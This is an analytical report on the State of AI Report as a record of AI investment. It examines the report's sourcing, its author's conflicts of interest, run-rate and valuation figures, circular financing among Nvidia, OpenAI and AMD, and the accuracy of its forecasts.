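# The State of AI Report as a record of AI investment

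## What the State of AI Report is and how its figures are gathered

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck on artificial intelligence. Nathan Benaich, founder of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has published it since 2018, and the ninth edition appeared on October 8, 2026. Each edition covers the past year's research, business and politics and ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, which Benaich and his team later grade on a public scorecard. Anyone may reuse the slides if they give credit. Air Street Capital's *About the State of AI* lists the Financial Times, Bloomberg, The Economist and Harvard's Belfer Center among the organizations that have cited the report.

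The deck is useful for studying AI investment because it puts nine years of funding rounds, company revenues and chip purchases in one place. But other people produced most of those numbers, and the person who selects them invests in AI companies for a living.

### Editions and authors

The dates up to 2025 in the table below come from the website's reference page, Benaich's *State of AI Report*. The page counts for those editions and the date of the 2026 edition come from the archive index, Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*. The length of the latest PDF comes from *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), by the Korean developer community PyTorchKR.

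| Edition | Published | Pages | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | June 29 | 156 | Benaich and Hogarth |
| 2019 | June 28 | 136 | Benaich and Hogarth |
| 2020 | October 1 | 177 | Benaich and Hogarth |
| 2021 | October 12 | 188 | Benaich and Hogarth |
| 2022 | October 11 | 114 | Benaich and Hogarth |
| 2023 | October 12 | 163 | Benaich |
| 2024 | October 10 | 213 | Benaich (the deck also lists Chalmers) |
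| 2025 | October 9 | 313 | Benaich |
| 2026 | October 8 | 244 | Benaich |

The early editions had sections on research, talent, industry, politics and predictions. The 2022 edition, which was the shortest, introduced a safety section, and by 2024 the talent section was gone. The 2025 edition was the longest and added a survey of people who work with AI.

An edition that comes out in early October cannot include a full year's revenue or spending for that year, which helps explain why the State of AI Report relies on annualized figures and companies' forecasts.

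Benaich, who has a doctorate in cancer research and has invested in AI companies since 2013, wrote the first five editions with Ian Hogarth, a co-founder of the concert service Songkick. The biographical note in the 2021 *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021) describes Hogarth as an angel investor in more than 100 start-ups, meaning that he put his own money into them. After the 2022 edition, he went to lead the British government's AI safety taskforce.

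The report is a small operation with one editor. Benaich's reference page names him as sole author since 2023, and only his name is on the cover of the 2024 *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024), but he and Alex Chalmers both appear under "About the authors" and sign the closing slide. Chalmers was Air Street's platform lead and had previously advised technology companies and investors on policy and positioning. In other years, helpers received thanks rather than a byline. For the 2026 report, Air Street advertised for a remote research assistant to build charts and slides, check facts and coordinate the peer review, at up to $3,000 for about 30 days of work between July and September.

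### From a source to a slide

Someone at Air Street chooses each figure in the deck. Benaich and Chalmers introduced the 2024 edition as "a compilation of the most interesting things we've seen", and Air Street Press, the firm's publishing arm, describes the aim as "an opinionated analysis". Because the material is picked rather than sampled, the fact that a company or funding round gets a slide doesn't show whether it is typical of the market.

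Many of the report's figures come from companies reporting on themselves. In his launch text for the latest edition, *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) cites Anthropic for the share of its model development that its own Claude models lead, and CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips), for the amount of electrical power its data centers use. CoreWeave's figure is more reliable because CoreWeave is a listed company and answers to securities regulators for what it reports, while Anthropic's figure comes from an internal index that the company designed.

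Press reports fill some of the gaps. For example, Anthropic rents a data center called Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month. Air Street Capital's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) attributes that price to the press and notes that neither company's announcement includes it.

Most of the remaining figures come from firms and research groups that collect data, and the main thing to check is whom the data cover. Ramp sells payment cards and spending software to businesses, so it can see which of its customers pay for AI tools. In the 2025 launch essay, Air Street Press (2025) wrote that 44 percent of US businesses now paid for AI, up from 5 percent in 2023. But Ramp's records cover its own customers, not US businesses in general. A later page on the site, *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), captions the same slide as paid adoption in "Ramp's customer base", which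 is a narrower and safer claim.

Standard Metrics, a firm that gathers start-ups' financial data for their investors, supplies growth rates. In its preliminary figures for the second quarter of 2026, companies built around AI, with annualized revenue between $1 million and $20 million, grew 256 percent in a year at the 75th percentile. The matching figure for companies that had added AI to existing software was 90 percent. Three quarters of a group fall below the 75th percentile, so both figures describe strong performers rather than typical companies. Benaich warns that the comparison does not establish that adopting AI causes faster growth, but says in the same sentence that he suspects it does.

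The research group Epoch AI provides more technical estimates. It calculates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of AI tests has fallen 47 percent each quarter since 2023. Benaich restates this as a roughly 13-fold drop each year, which is correct because four quarterly drops leave the cost at 0.53⁴, or about a thirteenth, of its starting level.

Once the team has made the slides, outside reviewers read them. Benaich and Chalmers thank 12 reviewers for the 2024 edition, and Air Street Press thanks 17 for 2025. Three names appear on both lists. One of the 2024 reviewers, Corina Gurau, was not entirely an outsider, having helped produce the previous edition as a member of Air Street's own team, according to Air Street Capital's *2023 report launch* (2023). Neither list shows who checked which slides. Reviewers who know the field can catch a misread paper or a wrong unit, but they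 cannot audit Ramp's customer records or OpenAI's accounts. For most of the money figures, then, the review can check whether Air Street copied and described a number correctly, but the number's accuracy still depends on its source.

### What Air Street measures itself

The Compute Index is one of two parts of the project that produce new data. Air Street Press's *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* dates it to the 2022 edition. Only one of the index's two halves is a measurement, in which Zeta Alpha, a data partner, counts how many AI research papers mention each type of chip. The current year's count is partly a forecast. According to the notes to Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report Compute Index* (2026), the 2026 totals combine papers up to September 1 with a projection for the second half of the year.

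The other half of the index counts the chips in large computing clusters, which Air Street compiles from company filings, press reports and analysts. The counts for national supercomputers are exact because their operators publish them, but those for large companies are "best available estimates". For example, the figure of 550,000 chips for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's largest site, is based on a post by Elon Musk on X. Air Street separates chips that are running from those that companies are still installing or have only announced, and it removes entries that no longer seem plausible. In October 2026 it dropped a reported plan for 36,000 chips in Malaysia because the operator's press release was inconsistent with a cluster of that size. It also notes that most of the computing power that frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) have contracted for is stated as an "up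 to" maximum, so the totals mostly show what the labs might use.

The second original source is the 2025 practitioner survey, which had about 1,200 respondents. About 95 percent of them used AI at work or at home, and 76 percent paid for it themselves. The finance blogger Dubach (2025), in *The State of AI Report 2025*, objected that the survey was small and open to anyone, and that a line putting AI use among "professionals" at 95 percent was obviously wrong. Another reader told Air Street Press in a comment that nobody should draw conclusions from the survey because its questions broke the standards of questionnaire design. Air Street replied that it had wanted an informal snapshot of its community and had modeled many questions on other industry surveys, and it agreed that better construction would give better data. Benaich's later page describes the respondents as highly educated and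 geographically concentrated. The survey is some evidence of how keen AI users behave, but it has little value as a measure of demand across the economy, which is what an investor would want from it.

### Four terms for money

**Run rate** is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually one month's revenue times twelve. For a fast-growing company, it is much higher than the revenue earned over the past year. Suppose a lab earns $100 million a month in the first quarter, $200 million a month in the second, $400 million a month in the third and $800 million a month in the fourth. Its revenue for the year is $4.5 billion, but its run rate in December is 12 × $800 million, or $9.6 billion. The run rate would match the following year's revenue only if monthly revenue that year averaged $800 million.

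"Annualized revenue" usually means the same thing, and it is easy to misread. The education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in *The Year AI Went Industrial*, its review of the 2025 edition, that 16 companies "made nearly $18.5 billion in annualized revenue as of August". The companies were earning at a pace that would bring in that much over twelve months, but they had not yet made it.

A private company's **valuation** is the price for the whole company implied by its latest funding round. In 2025 Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI, raised $1.375 billion at a valuation of more than $10 billion. The new money would buy less than 14 percent of the company at that price, but the deal's terms determine the valuation of the whole company. A valuation can also become outdated because it doesn't change until the next round.

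**Enterprise value** is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. It approximates the net cost of buying the company, because the buyer takes on the debt and gets the cash. A company with shares worth $100 billion, debts of $20 billion and $5 billion in cash has an enterprise value of $115 billion. For listed companies, it moves with the share price every trading day, so the total can rise because investors have become more optimistic, even if no one has put new money into AI.

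**Capex**, short for capital expenditure, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The figure for a year still in progress includes planned spending as well as money already spent. For 2026, Benaich adds up the guidance (what a company expects to spend) of four American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies.

### The author's interests

Air Street invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in what it calls AI-first companies, in the United States and Europe. Air Street Press' *2025 Year in Review* counts 18 active companies in its second fund. It names Poolside, a first-fund company that develops AI models and in which Air Street was a first investor. The review also covers Benaich's "angel and pre-Air Street portfolio", which includes Crusoe and Lambda, two companies that sell computing power.

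Some of these companies appear in the State of AI Report itself. In the 2026 launch text, Benaich names Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey as his investments while arguing that robotics is close to a breakthrough, and he calls the protein-design company Profluent "my portfolio company". But he doesn't disclose his investments consistently. In the same passage on science, he cites a drug from Enveda as a sign of progress without mentioning that the 2025 review included Enveda in his earlier portfolio. The 2025 launch essay featured Profluent's research with no such disclosure. The Compute Index counts a Lambda cluster and a site that Crusoe built for Oracle and OpenAI, and the source notes for those entries don't mention his stakes in Lambda and Crusoe.

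On the website, Benaich lists independence first among the qualities that set the report apart, by which he means that "it is not sponsored by any AI vendor or lab". In the disclosure at the back of the 2024 deck, on slide 208, however, the authors "declare a number of conflicts of interest". They invest in or advise, "personally or via funds", private and public companies "whose work is cited in this report", and they refer readers to Air Street's portfolio page for names. DeepLearning.AI's review of the next edition called the conflicts "unspecified", which is a fair description of the slides, since readers have to look up the holdings and match them to the companies in the deck.

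The two statements are compatible, because a report paid for by a venture firm doesn't need AI companies as sponsors. But a venture firm gains when money flows into AI and when it is known as an authority on the subject. This doesn't show that any particular number is wrong, and the biggest numbers are about OpenAI, Anthropic and the hyperscalers, which neither the 2025 review nor the 2026 launch text names as holdings. Benaich's interest is most closely tied to the investment figures through Crusoe and Lambda, whose business depends on other companies continuing to buy computing power.

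## What the report recorded about funding, valuations, revenues and compute deals

Most of the money figures in the State of AI Report measure different things, so it is rarely safe to read them as one series. Benaich and his co-authors chose new measures as the industry changed. For example, the 2023 edition recorded just over $18 billion of start-up funding, while the 2026 edition recorded about $733 billion of planned corporate spending.

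### Funding

Benaich's later list of the 2021 edition's main findings includes record venture capital funding and the first stock market listings of drug discovery companies built around AI. By 2023 technology valuations had slumped, and he wrote that companies building generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) had saved venture capital by raising over $18 billion.

In the 2024 edition, Benaich and Chalmers put investment in AI companies of all kinds at close to $100 billion. The 2023 figure covered only generative AI, so the fivefold difference between the two doesn't measure growth in funding. The 2024 total also depended on a few huge deals. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI raised about $6 billion each, together roughly an eighth of the total, and rounds of $250 million or more had dominated AI funding for two years. The total is therefore a poor measure of how easily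 an ordinary AI start-up could raise money. Investors were also struggling to get their money out, because few companies were listing on the stock market and acquisitions were 23 percent below their 2021 peak.

According to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025), Benaich's deck showed that American AI companies received $109 billion of private investment in 2025, or 81 percent of the world total. The EU attracted $8 billion, and China attracted $5 billion, down from its peak of $16 billion in 2018. Private investment is a poor guide to China's total AI spending, since it leaves out state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits.

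### Valuations and pseudo-acquisitions

The best-known valuation figure is the 2024 edition's total of nearly $9 trillion for AI companies. It combines the enterprise value of listed companies with the value of private ones, and the listed companies alone were worth more than the whole group had been in 2023. The slide's text doesn't list the companies, but it attributes the rise to "a small handful" of listed ones. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had passed $3 trillion that June, so if the total includes Nvidia, it accounts for about a third of the value.

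Totals based on share prices can change quickly. In February 2026, after Anthropic released tools for office work, software companies lost nearly $285 billion of market value in two weeks, by Benaich's account, and their shares later recovered sharply.

Another problem is that private valuations can run far ahead of sales. Benaich and Chalmers noted that many generative AI start-ups were raising money at more than 100 times their revenue. They also calculated that the $6 billion invested in Nvidia's start-up rivals since 2016 had grown to $31 billion, but would have grown to $120 billion in Nvidia shares. The comparison relies on hindsight, but it also makes the start-ups look better than they should, because an investor can sell Nvidia shares on any trading day and may find no buyer for a stake in a private company.

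Some investors exited through what the 2024 edition calls **pseudo-acquisitions**. In these deals, a large technology company hires a start-up's founders and much of its team, and compensates its investors through a fee to license its technology. The start-up stops building its own models. Not formally taking over the start-up can help the large company avoid a merger review.

Google paid $2.5 billion in such a deal with Character.ai, which had raised $193 million. Microsoft paid $650 million in its deal with Inflection, less than half of the $1.5 billion Inflection had raised. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, but the slide doesn't include a price. Regulators in the United States and Europe soon began examining these arrangements. Inflection's case shows that the valuation in a funding round may be much higher than what investors eventually recover.

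### Lab revenues

In the 2024 edition, Benaich and Chalmers reported that OpenAI's revenue was on course to triple within a year, but that its losses were still growing because of the cost of training and running models and paying staff. According to Science|Business, the 2025 edition put the total annual revenue of large labs and leading AI companies at $20 billion. This figure is probably rounded from the nearly $18.5 billion of annualized revenue that *The Year AI Went Industrial* gives for 16 companies.

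The 2026 edition's revenue figures cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Their combined annualized run rate more than tripled, from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by late summer, including subscriptions, coding products and sales to other software developers. If their monthly revenue rose steadily from $2.5 billion to $8.75 billion over eight months, they earned about $45 billion in that period, less than half the $105 billion run rate.

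Some evidence suggests that smaller companies were growing quickly too. The 2024 edition used data from the payments company Stripe on its 100 highest-grossing AI companies. Those that reached $30 million in annualized revenue took 20 months on average, against 65 months for comparable subscription software companies. In 2025 Air Street Press added that the average contract for an AI product was worth $530,000 and that more than 80 percent of customers stayed for a year. These figures show that successful AI companies had paying customers, but not whether they made a profit or how many others failed.

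### Compute spending

The figures for data centers and chips mix proposals and company forecasts with equipment already in operation. The figures in the table come from Benaich's page on the 2025 edition and his launch text for 2026.

| Figure | Edition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion and 10 gigawatts | 2025 | The proposed size of Stargate, a four-year US building program led by OpenAI and its partners |
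| About $733 billion | 2026 | Total capex that four US hyperscalers expect for 2026 |
| 1.5 gigawatts | 2026 | Power active at CoreWeave's data centers at the end of June |
| 4.2 gigawatts | 2026 | Power CoreWeave had under contract by August 11 |
| Nearly $68 billion | 2026 | Planned value of at least 45 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter |

Benaich captioned the Stargate slide "Announced capacity is not operating capacity". CoreWeave, for example, had about 36 percent as much power running as it had under contract. PyTorchKR relays the 2026 edition's warning against adding the two numbers together. Stargate's figures imply a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, closing the 2.7-gigawatt gap between CoreWeave's contracted and active power would cost roughly $135 billion.

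The $68 billion figure is also easy to misread. Benaich explained that a similar figure in the 2025 edition, $64 billion, was the value of the affected projects and that not all of it was permanently lost. Such a figure includes the full value of a project even if it opens only six months late.

The hyperscalers' $733 billion in capex is the most certain of the large figures, because these companies can pay for much of the building from their own profits, but it includes some spending unrelated to AI. Frontier labs and neoclouds don't have profits on that scale, so they need outside money to buy computing power, and some of that money comes from the companies that sell them the computing power.

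### How a circular deal works

In a circular deal, a supplier funds a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to produce.

| Step | Chipmaker's books | Lab's books |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker buys new shares in the lab | $10 billion less cash, $10 billion more in shares | $10 billion more cash |
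| The lab buys chips | $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit | $10 billion less cash, $10 billion more in equipment |
| The chips age over five years | No direct effect | A cost of $2 billion a year |

After the second step, the chipmaker has spent a net $3 billion in cash, yet it has reported a $7 billion profit and owns $10 billion of shares in the lab. The chips are real and the sale may be legal, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet.

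If outside customers pay the lab $4 billion a year for its AI services, the lab can cover the $2 billion annual cost of its chips and have money left for electricity and staff. It may also order more chips with its own money. In that case, the chipmaker's investment has simply helped a good customer start sooner.

Now suppose outside customers pay only $1 billion a year. The lab can't cover its costs, so it stops ordering chips and its shares lose most of their value. If the chipmaker's stake falls to $2 billion, the chipmaker must record an $8 billion loss, which is more than the original $7 billion profit. It also loses a customer at the same time, because the same shortage of demand causes both losses. If the lab has borrowed money, its lenders may lose some of it.

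A supplier can also help a customer with a guarantee, which is a promise to pay if the customer doesn't. The supplier pays nothing at first. But if the lab in this example signed a $10 billion lease and stopped paying with $6 billion still due, a chipmaker that guaranteed the lease would owe that $6 billion, minus whatever a new tenant paid.

### Nvidia, OpenAI and AMD

Nvidia's deal with OpenAI has changed several times. In September 2025 the companies signed a non-binding letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's expansion. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* noted that OpenAI would deploy 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, at a cost of about $500 billion. Even the full $100 billion would have covered only a fifth of that cost, and OpenAI would have had to get the rest from customers, investors or lenders.

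By February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the $100 billion investment in OpenAI "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia instead took a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In July the press reported that Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data center. The companies signed a smaller guarantee, of $105 billion, in August, according to Francis (2026) in *Is there an AI bubble?*, a public map of deals between AI companies. He puts the total Nvidia financing that the press had reported in July at $600 billion.

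The $30 billion stake works like the shares in the example above. The guarantee costs Nvidia little as long as OpenAI pays its bills. But if OpenAI, one of Nvidia's biggest customers, ran short of money, Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion just as OpenAI stopped buying.

AMD, a rival chipmaker, used its own shares instead of cash. It gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI earns them in stages as it deploys AMD's chips and meets other targets. Activant Capital, an investment firm, lists the terms as 160 million warrants, each for one share at one cent, when AMD's shares were worth $230. At that share value, OpenAI could buy $36.8 billion of shares for $1.6 million and sell them to help pay for the chips.

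In effect, the warrants give OpenAI a very large discount, funded by diluting AMD's other shareholders. If outside demand fell short, AMD would have no cash investment in OpenAI to write off, but it would lose the expected orders. Its share price would probably fall too, reducing the value of the warrants when OpenAI most needed the money.

Other deals involve more companies. Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game* describes an arrangement in which Nvidia owns 5 percent of CoreWeave, CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to OpenAI, and OpenAI owns a stake of about $350 million in CoreWeave. Outsiders have trouble adding up such arrangements. Fortune (2025) pointed out that many of Nvidia's investments are individually too small to require disclosure in its financial filings, even though they may be significant together.

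### Hidden debt and the "central bank for AI"

In the 2025 edition, Benaich wrote that technology giants were turning to "exotic financial structures" to raise money, and that this "financial sleight of hand" concealed the industry's "mountains of debt". One such structure is a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for a single deal. Global Finance describes a $20 billion deal in which xAI leases Nvidia chips with an option to own them. Part of the funding comes through a vehicle in which Nvidia has invested. When a vehicle like this borrows to buy chips, the debt can appear in the vehicle's accounts rather than the AI company's, even though the AI company's rent repays it.

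The charge is partly fair, because an investor who looks only at a company's reported borrowing will miss some of what it has promised to pay. But large leases and guarantees usually appear elsewhere in a listed company's filings, so "conceal" is too strong for many of them. Hidden debt is a separate problem from circularity, because a company can borrow through a special purpose vehicle without taking any money from its suppliers.

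Benaich's tone changed in the next edition. His 2026 launch text doesn't repeat the accusation. He writes that Nvidia is "cementing its role as the 'central bank for AI'" as its market value approaches $6 trillion, and cites as evidence its partnership with six financial institutions, which aims to mobilize over $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

The partners are Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Nvidia's announcement describes the $500 billion as outside capital that the new financing platforms are "designed to mobilize over time". It is a target, and the announcement doesn't commit any of the six to a particular amount. Each will decide separately whether to fund a project, after assessing the customer, the expected demand and the equipment's future value.

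Nvidia's promise is also conditional. It says it will decide case by case whether to support a project's residual value, meaning what the equipment is still worth when the financing ends. This support would be limited to 25 percent of the deal, so if Nvidia gave the maximum to every project in a $500 billion program, it could lose up to $125 billion.

Nvidia says the plan answers the criticism of circular financing because independent investors will provide the capital and judge the risks. This is an improvement on an arrangement in which the supplier provides all the money. Nvidia also argues that its chips hold their value, and reports that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. But demand was very strong during that period. The support would matter most in a slump, when many customers might give up their chips at once and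 resale prices would fall.

The comparison with a central bank also fails here. A central bank can create money to lend in a crisis, but Nvidia has to earn or borrow it, and much of what Nvidia earns comes from the companies it would need to rescue.

### The dispute over the risk

Critics mainly worry that these deals make demand look stronger than it is. S&P Global (2026) wrote in February that complex financial engineering had let frontier labs keep growing while "obscuring true fiscal demand". It added that the labs' commitments to computing power and data centers were several times larger than even their most optimistic long-term revenue forecasts. The investor Tunguz (2025), in *Circular Financing*, compared Nvidia with Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment that lent money to its customers during the telecom boom of the late 1990s and took heavy losses when many of them failed.

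The main reply to the critics is that the demand is real. Nvidia makes this case in its financing announcement by listing AI labs, start-ups, large businesses, cloud providers and countries among the buyers. In a mid-2026 review of the industry, the technology news site SiliconANGLE compared AI capacity with the telecom networks of 1999. Those networks opened before there was enough traffic to fill them, whereas customers with revenue have bought the AI capacity being built in 2026 before it has power.

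That is strong evidence that customers want the data centers, but weaker evidence that they can pay for them. Francis reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power, against $17 billion of revenue in the latest quarter. About half of the total falls due before the end of 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. That rate could reach $110 billion in well under a year if revenue kept growing as it did in 2026, but if growth stalled, Anthropic would have to keep raising money to meet its commitments.

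By Francis's count, Nvidia held $99 billion of shares in its customers in late July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. That was more than its revenue for the quarter. Investors had become a little more cautious by November, when OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, lower than it had wanted.

Events that same month showed how far the system had come to depend on Nvidia. According to Francis, the company's board opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. With Huang absent, 이 (2026) asked whether the trouble could spread through the circle of investments, in *흔들리는 AI '순환 금융' 생태계*, an article in South Korea's Financial News. 이 identified cloud companies as the weak link because they had borrowed heavily to build data centers and were relying on demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

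## How the figures and forecasts held up

Several of the State of AI Report's best-known figures can now be checked against company accounts and other researchers' counts. Most measured something real, but their labels were sometimes broader than the data. The forecasts have a weaker record. Even by Benaich and his team's own grading, fewer than half came true in full.

### The share of businesses paying for AI

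Of the figures, the 2025 launch essay's claim that 44 percent of US businesses paid for AI held up worst. It covered only Ramp's customers, who numbered more than 40,000 according to Ramp's *Summer 2025 Business Spending Report* (2025). In a September update, Ramp (2025) noted that the Census Bureau's survey of businesses had put AI adoption at only 9 percent in August.

Ramp believes the Census Bureau undercounts, because survey answers can differ from what businesses actually do. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) gives its own estimate for March 2026 as 50.4 percent and the Census Bureau's as 18.9 percent. Even then, the government's figure was less than half the 44 percent that Air Street had published the previous October. Undercounting could explain part of the difference. But Ramp counts only businesses that pay for AI, while the Census Bureau applies the looser test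 of use, so Ramp's figure should be lower if both had accurate data on the same businesses. Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than the average business, since they already use software to manage their spending.

The loose label started with Ramp, whose own chart title calls the figure a share of "U.S. businesses". Benaich corrected his caption, but in July 2026 the website's reference page still gave the 44 percent figure without naming Ramp. Even Dubach, who warned readers about the bias of an investor's report, repeated the figure as a fact about American business.

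### Run rates against accounts

The 2026 edition put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $30 billion at the start of the year. That agrees with the year-end figures in the table, which come from Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026). The revenue figures for OpenAI come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and those for Anthropic come from Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026).

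| Company | Run rate at the end of 2025 | Revenue earned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $20 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Anthropic | About $9 billion | Nearly $4.6 billion |
| Both | About $29 billion | About $17.7 billion |

Treating the run rate as a year's revenue would have overstated the two companies' sales by nearly two-thirds. The error is larger for Anthropic because it was growing faster. OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.5-fold in 2025, from $3.7 billion in 2024, slightly more than the tripling the 2024 edition had described.

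Anthropic's later figures are easier to check because its stock market filing includes its accounts. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains that the company calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. For example, $5.5 billion of usage fees and $800 million of subscriptions would give a run rate of about $81 billion ($71.5 billion plus $9.6 billion).

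That was Anthropic's run rate on October 31. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year. The two figures are compatible because the quarter ended a month earlier and sales were still rising. But one unusually busy month can raise the run rate, and Anthropic warns that no outsider has verified the figure and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

The run rate can also include money from customers Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company estimated such customers provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026. At an $81 billion run rate, the same share would be roughly $4 billion to $6 billion.

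OpenAI's number is less certain. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion on October 8, the day the 2026 edition appeared. OpenAI had earlier indicated $70 billion for September, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026).

This correction probably doesn't undermine the edition's combined figure of $105 billion for late summer. If OpenAI had accounted for $70 billion of that, only $35 billion would have been left for Anthropic, about half of what its third-quarter revenue implies. Ehsan calculated that Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September. Adding OpenAI's corrected $50 billion gives $121 billion, so $105 billion a few weeks earlier is plausible.

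Fast-growing revenue didn't make OpenAI or Anthropic reliably profitable. OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited documents reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026) attributes the change to computing power that Anthropic rented on short terms, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

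### Stargate

In the 2025 launch essay, Air Street Press described Stargate as "a $500B, 10GW US mega-cluster" with four million chips. Stargate was a plan for data centers across the United States rather than a single cluster, and $500 billion was the top of the range. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, gives the planned investment as $100 billion to $500 billion by 2029.

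Much of the capacity wasn't due by late 2026. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle, which covers 4.5 of the 10 gigawatts announced for Stargate, doesn't begin until 2027. Stargate could still meet its 2029 target, but the launch essay's wording made planned capacity sound as if it already existed.

### Investment totals

Stanford's totals are much larger than Air Street's. The table compares Air Street's totals with Stanford's figures for private investment, which Stanford defines as financing, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

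| Edition | Air Street's figure | Stanford's figure for the full year | Likely main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over $18 billion, generative AI | $104.3 billion, all AI | Different set of companies |
| 2024 | Close to $100 billion, all AI | $151.5 billion, all AI | Edition appeared in October |
| 2025 | $109 billion, US | $285.9 billion, US | Edition appeared in October |

The country shares suggest that Air Street's 2025 figure covers part of 2025 and is not a misdated 2024 figure, although it is close to the roughly $110 billion of US investment that Stanford's growth rates imply for 2024. In Air Street's figures, the United States had 81 percent of the world total and China about 4 percent, compared with 83 and 4 percent in Stanford's figures for all of 2025 and 73 and 6 percent in its figures for 2024. A missing quarter alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between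 Air Street's 2025 figure and Stanford's, so Air Street's source probably also counted fewer kinds of deals.

Stanford also publishes a wider total for 2025, $581.7 billion, which includes acquisitions, minority stakes and stock market listings. Acquisitions account for $214 billion of it. That money goes mainly to the owners of the acquired companies, so it doesn't pay for new research or chips. Both of Stanford's totals leave out state money such as China's government guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

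The $733 billion of hyperscaler capex in the 2026 edition measures something different from either total, and adding it to either would count some money twice. A lab can spend an investor's money on renting computing power from a cloud company, which can then spend that money on a data center.

Stanford's series supports Air Street's account of the market's direction. Private AI investment reached $145.4 billion in 2021, which fits the 2021 edition's record, and then fell for two years. The boom in generative AI softened the slump but did not end it. Investment still fell by 8 percent in 2023, the year Benaich wrote that generative AI had saved venture capital.

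### The forecasting record

According to the accuracy page of the State of AI Report, each of the roughly ten forecasts in an edition is supposed to contain a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The next edition grades each forecast as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a short reason. A partial means the forecast got the direction right but failed a condition, such as the size of a deal. The authors say they never edit a forecast's wording after publication or quietly revise a grade.

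| Edition | Hits | Partials | Misses | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 45% |
| Total | 33 | 13 | 23 | 57% |

The strict hit rate, which ignores partials, is 33 out of 69, or 48 percent. The 2025 forecasts lowered it from 53 percent and produced five partials, compared with eight in all previous years combined.

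Many of the 2025 forecasts combined two events, and only part of each came true. For example, one predicted that President Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would strike it down. He issued the order, but the Court didn't strike it down. One of the two correct forecasts was that a Chinese lab would top a major leaderboard. Kimi K3 topped a web development ranking in July 2026. The incorrect ones included a forecast that a video game generated by AI in real time would become the most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch.

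### Forecasts about money

By July 2026 the State of AI Report had graded four forecasts that it classed as investment, with one hit, one partial and two misses. The reasons for these grades are in its scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*.

- In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth forecast that Chinese and American technology companies would buy European machine learning companies for more than $5 billion in total. This was a miss.
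- In 2022 they forecast that one of five American technology giants would invest more than $1 billion in a company working on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) or open-source AI. Microsoft put a further $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, a clear hit.
- In 2023 Benaich forecast that the market for new listings would revive, with at least one major AI company going public. He gave himself a partial because the chipmaker Cerebras had filed to list. This was generous, since the forecast required a listing.
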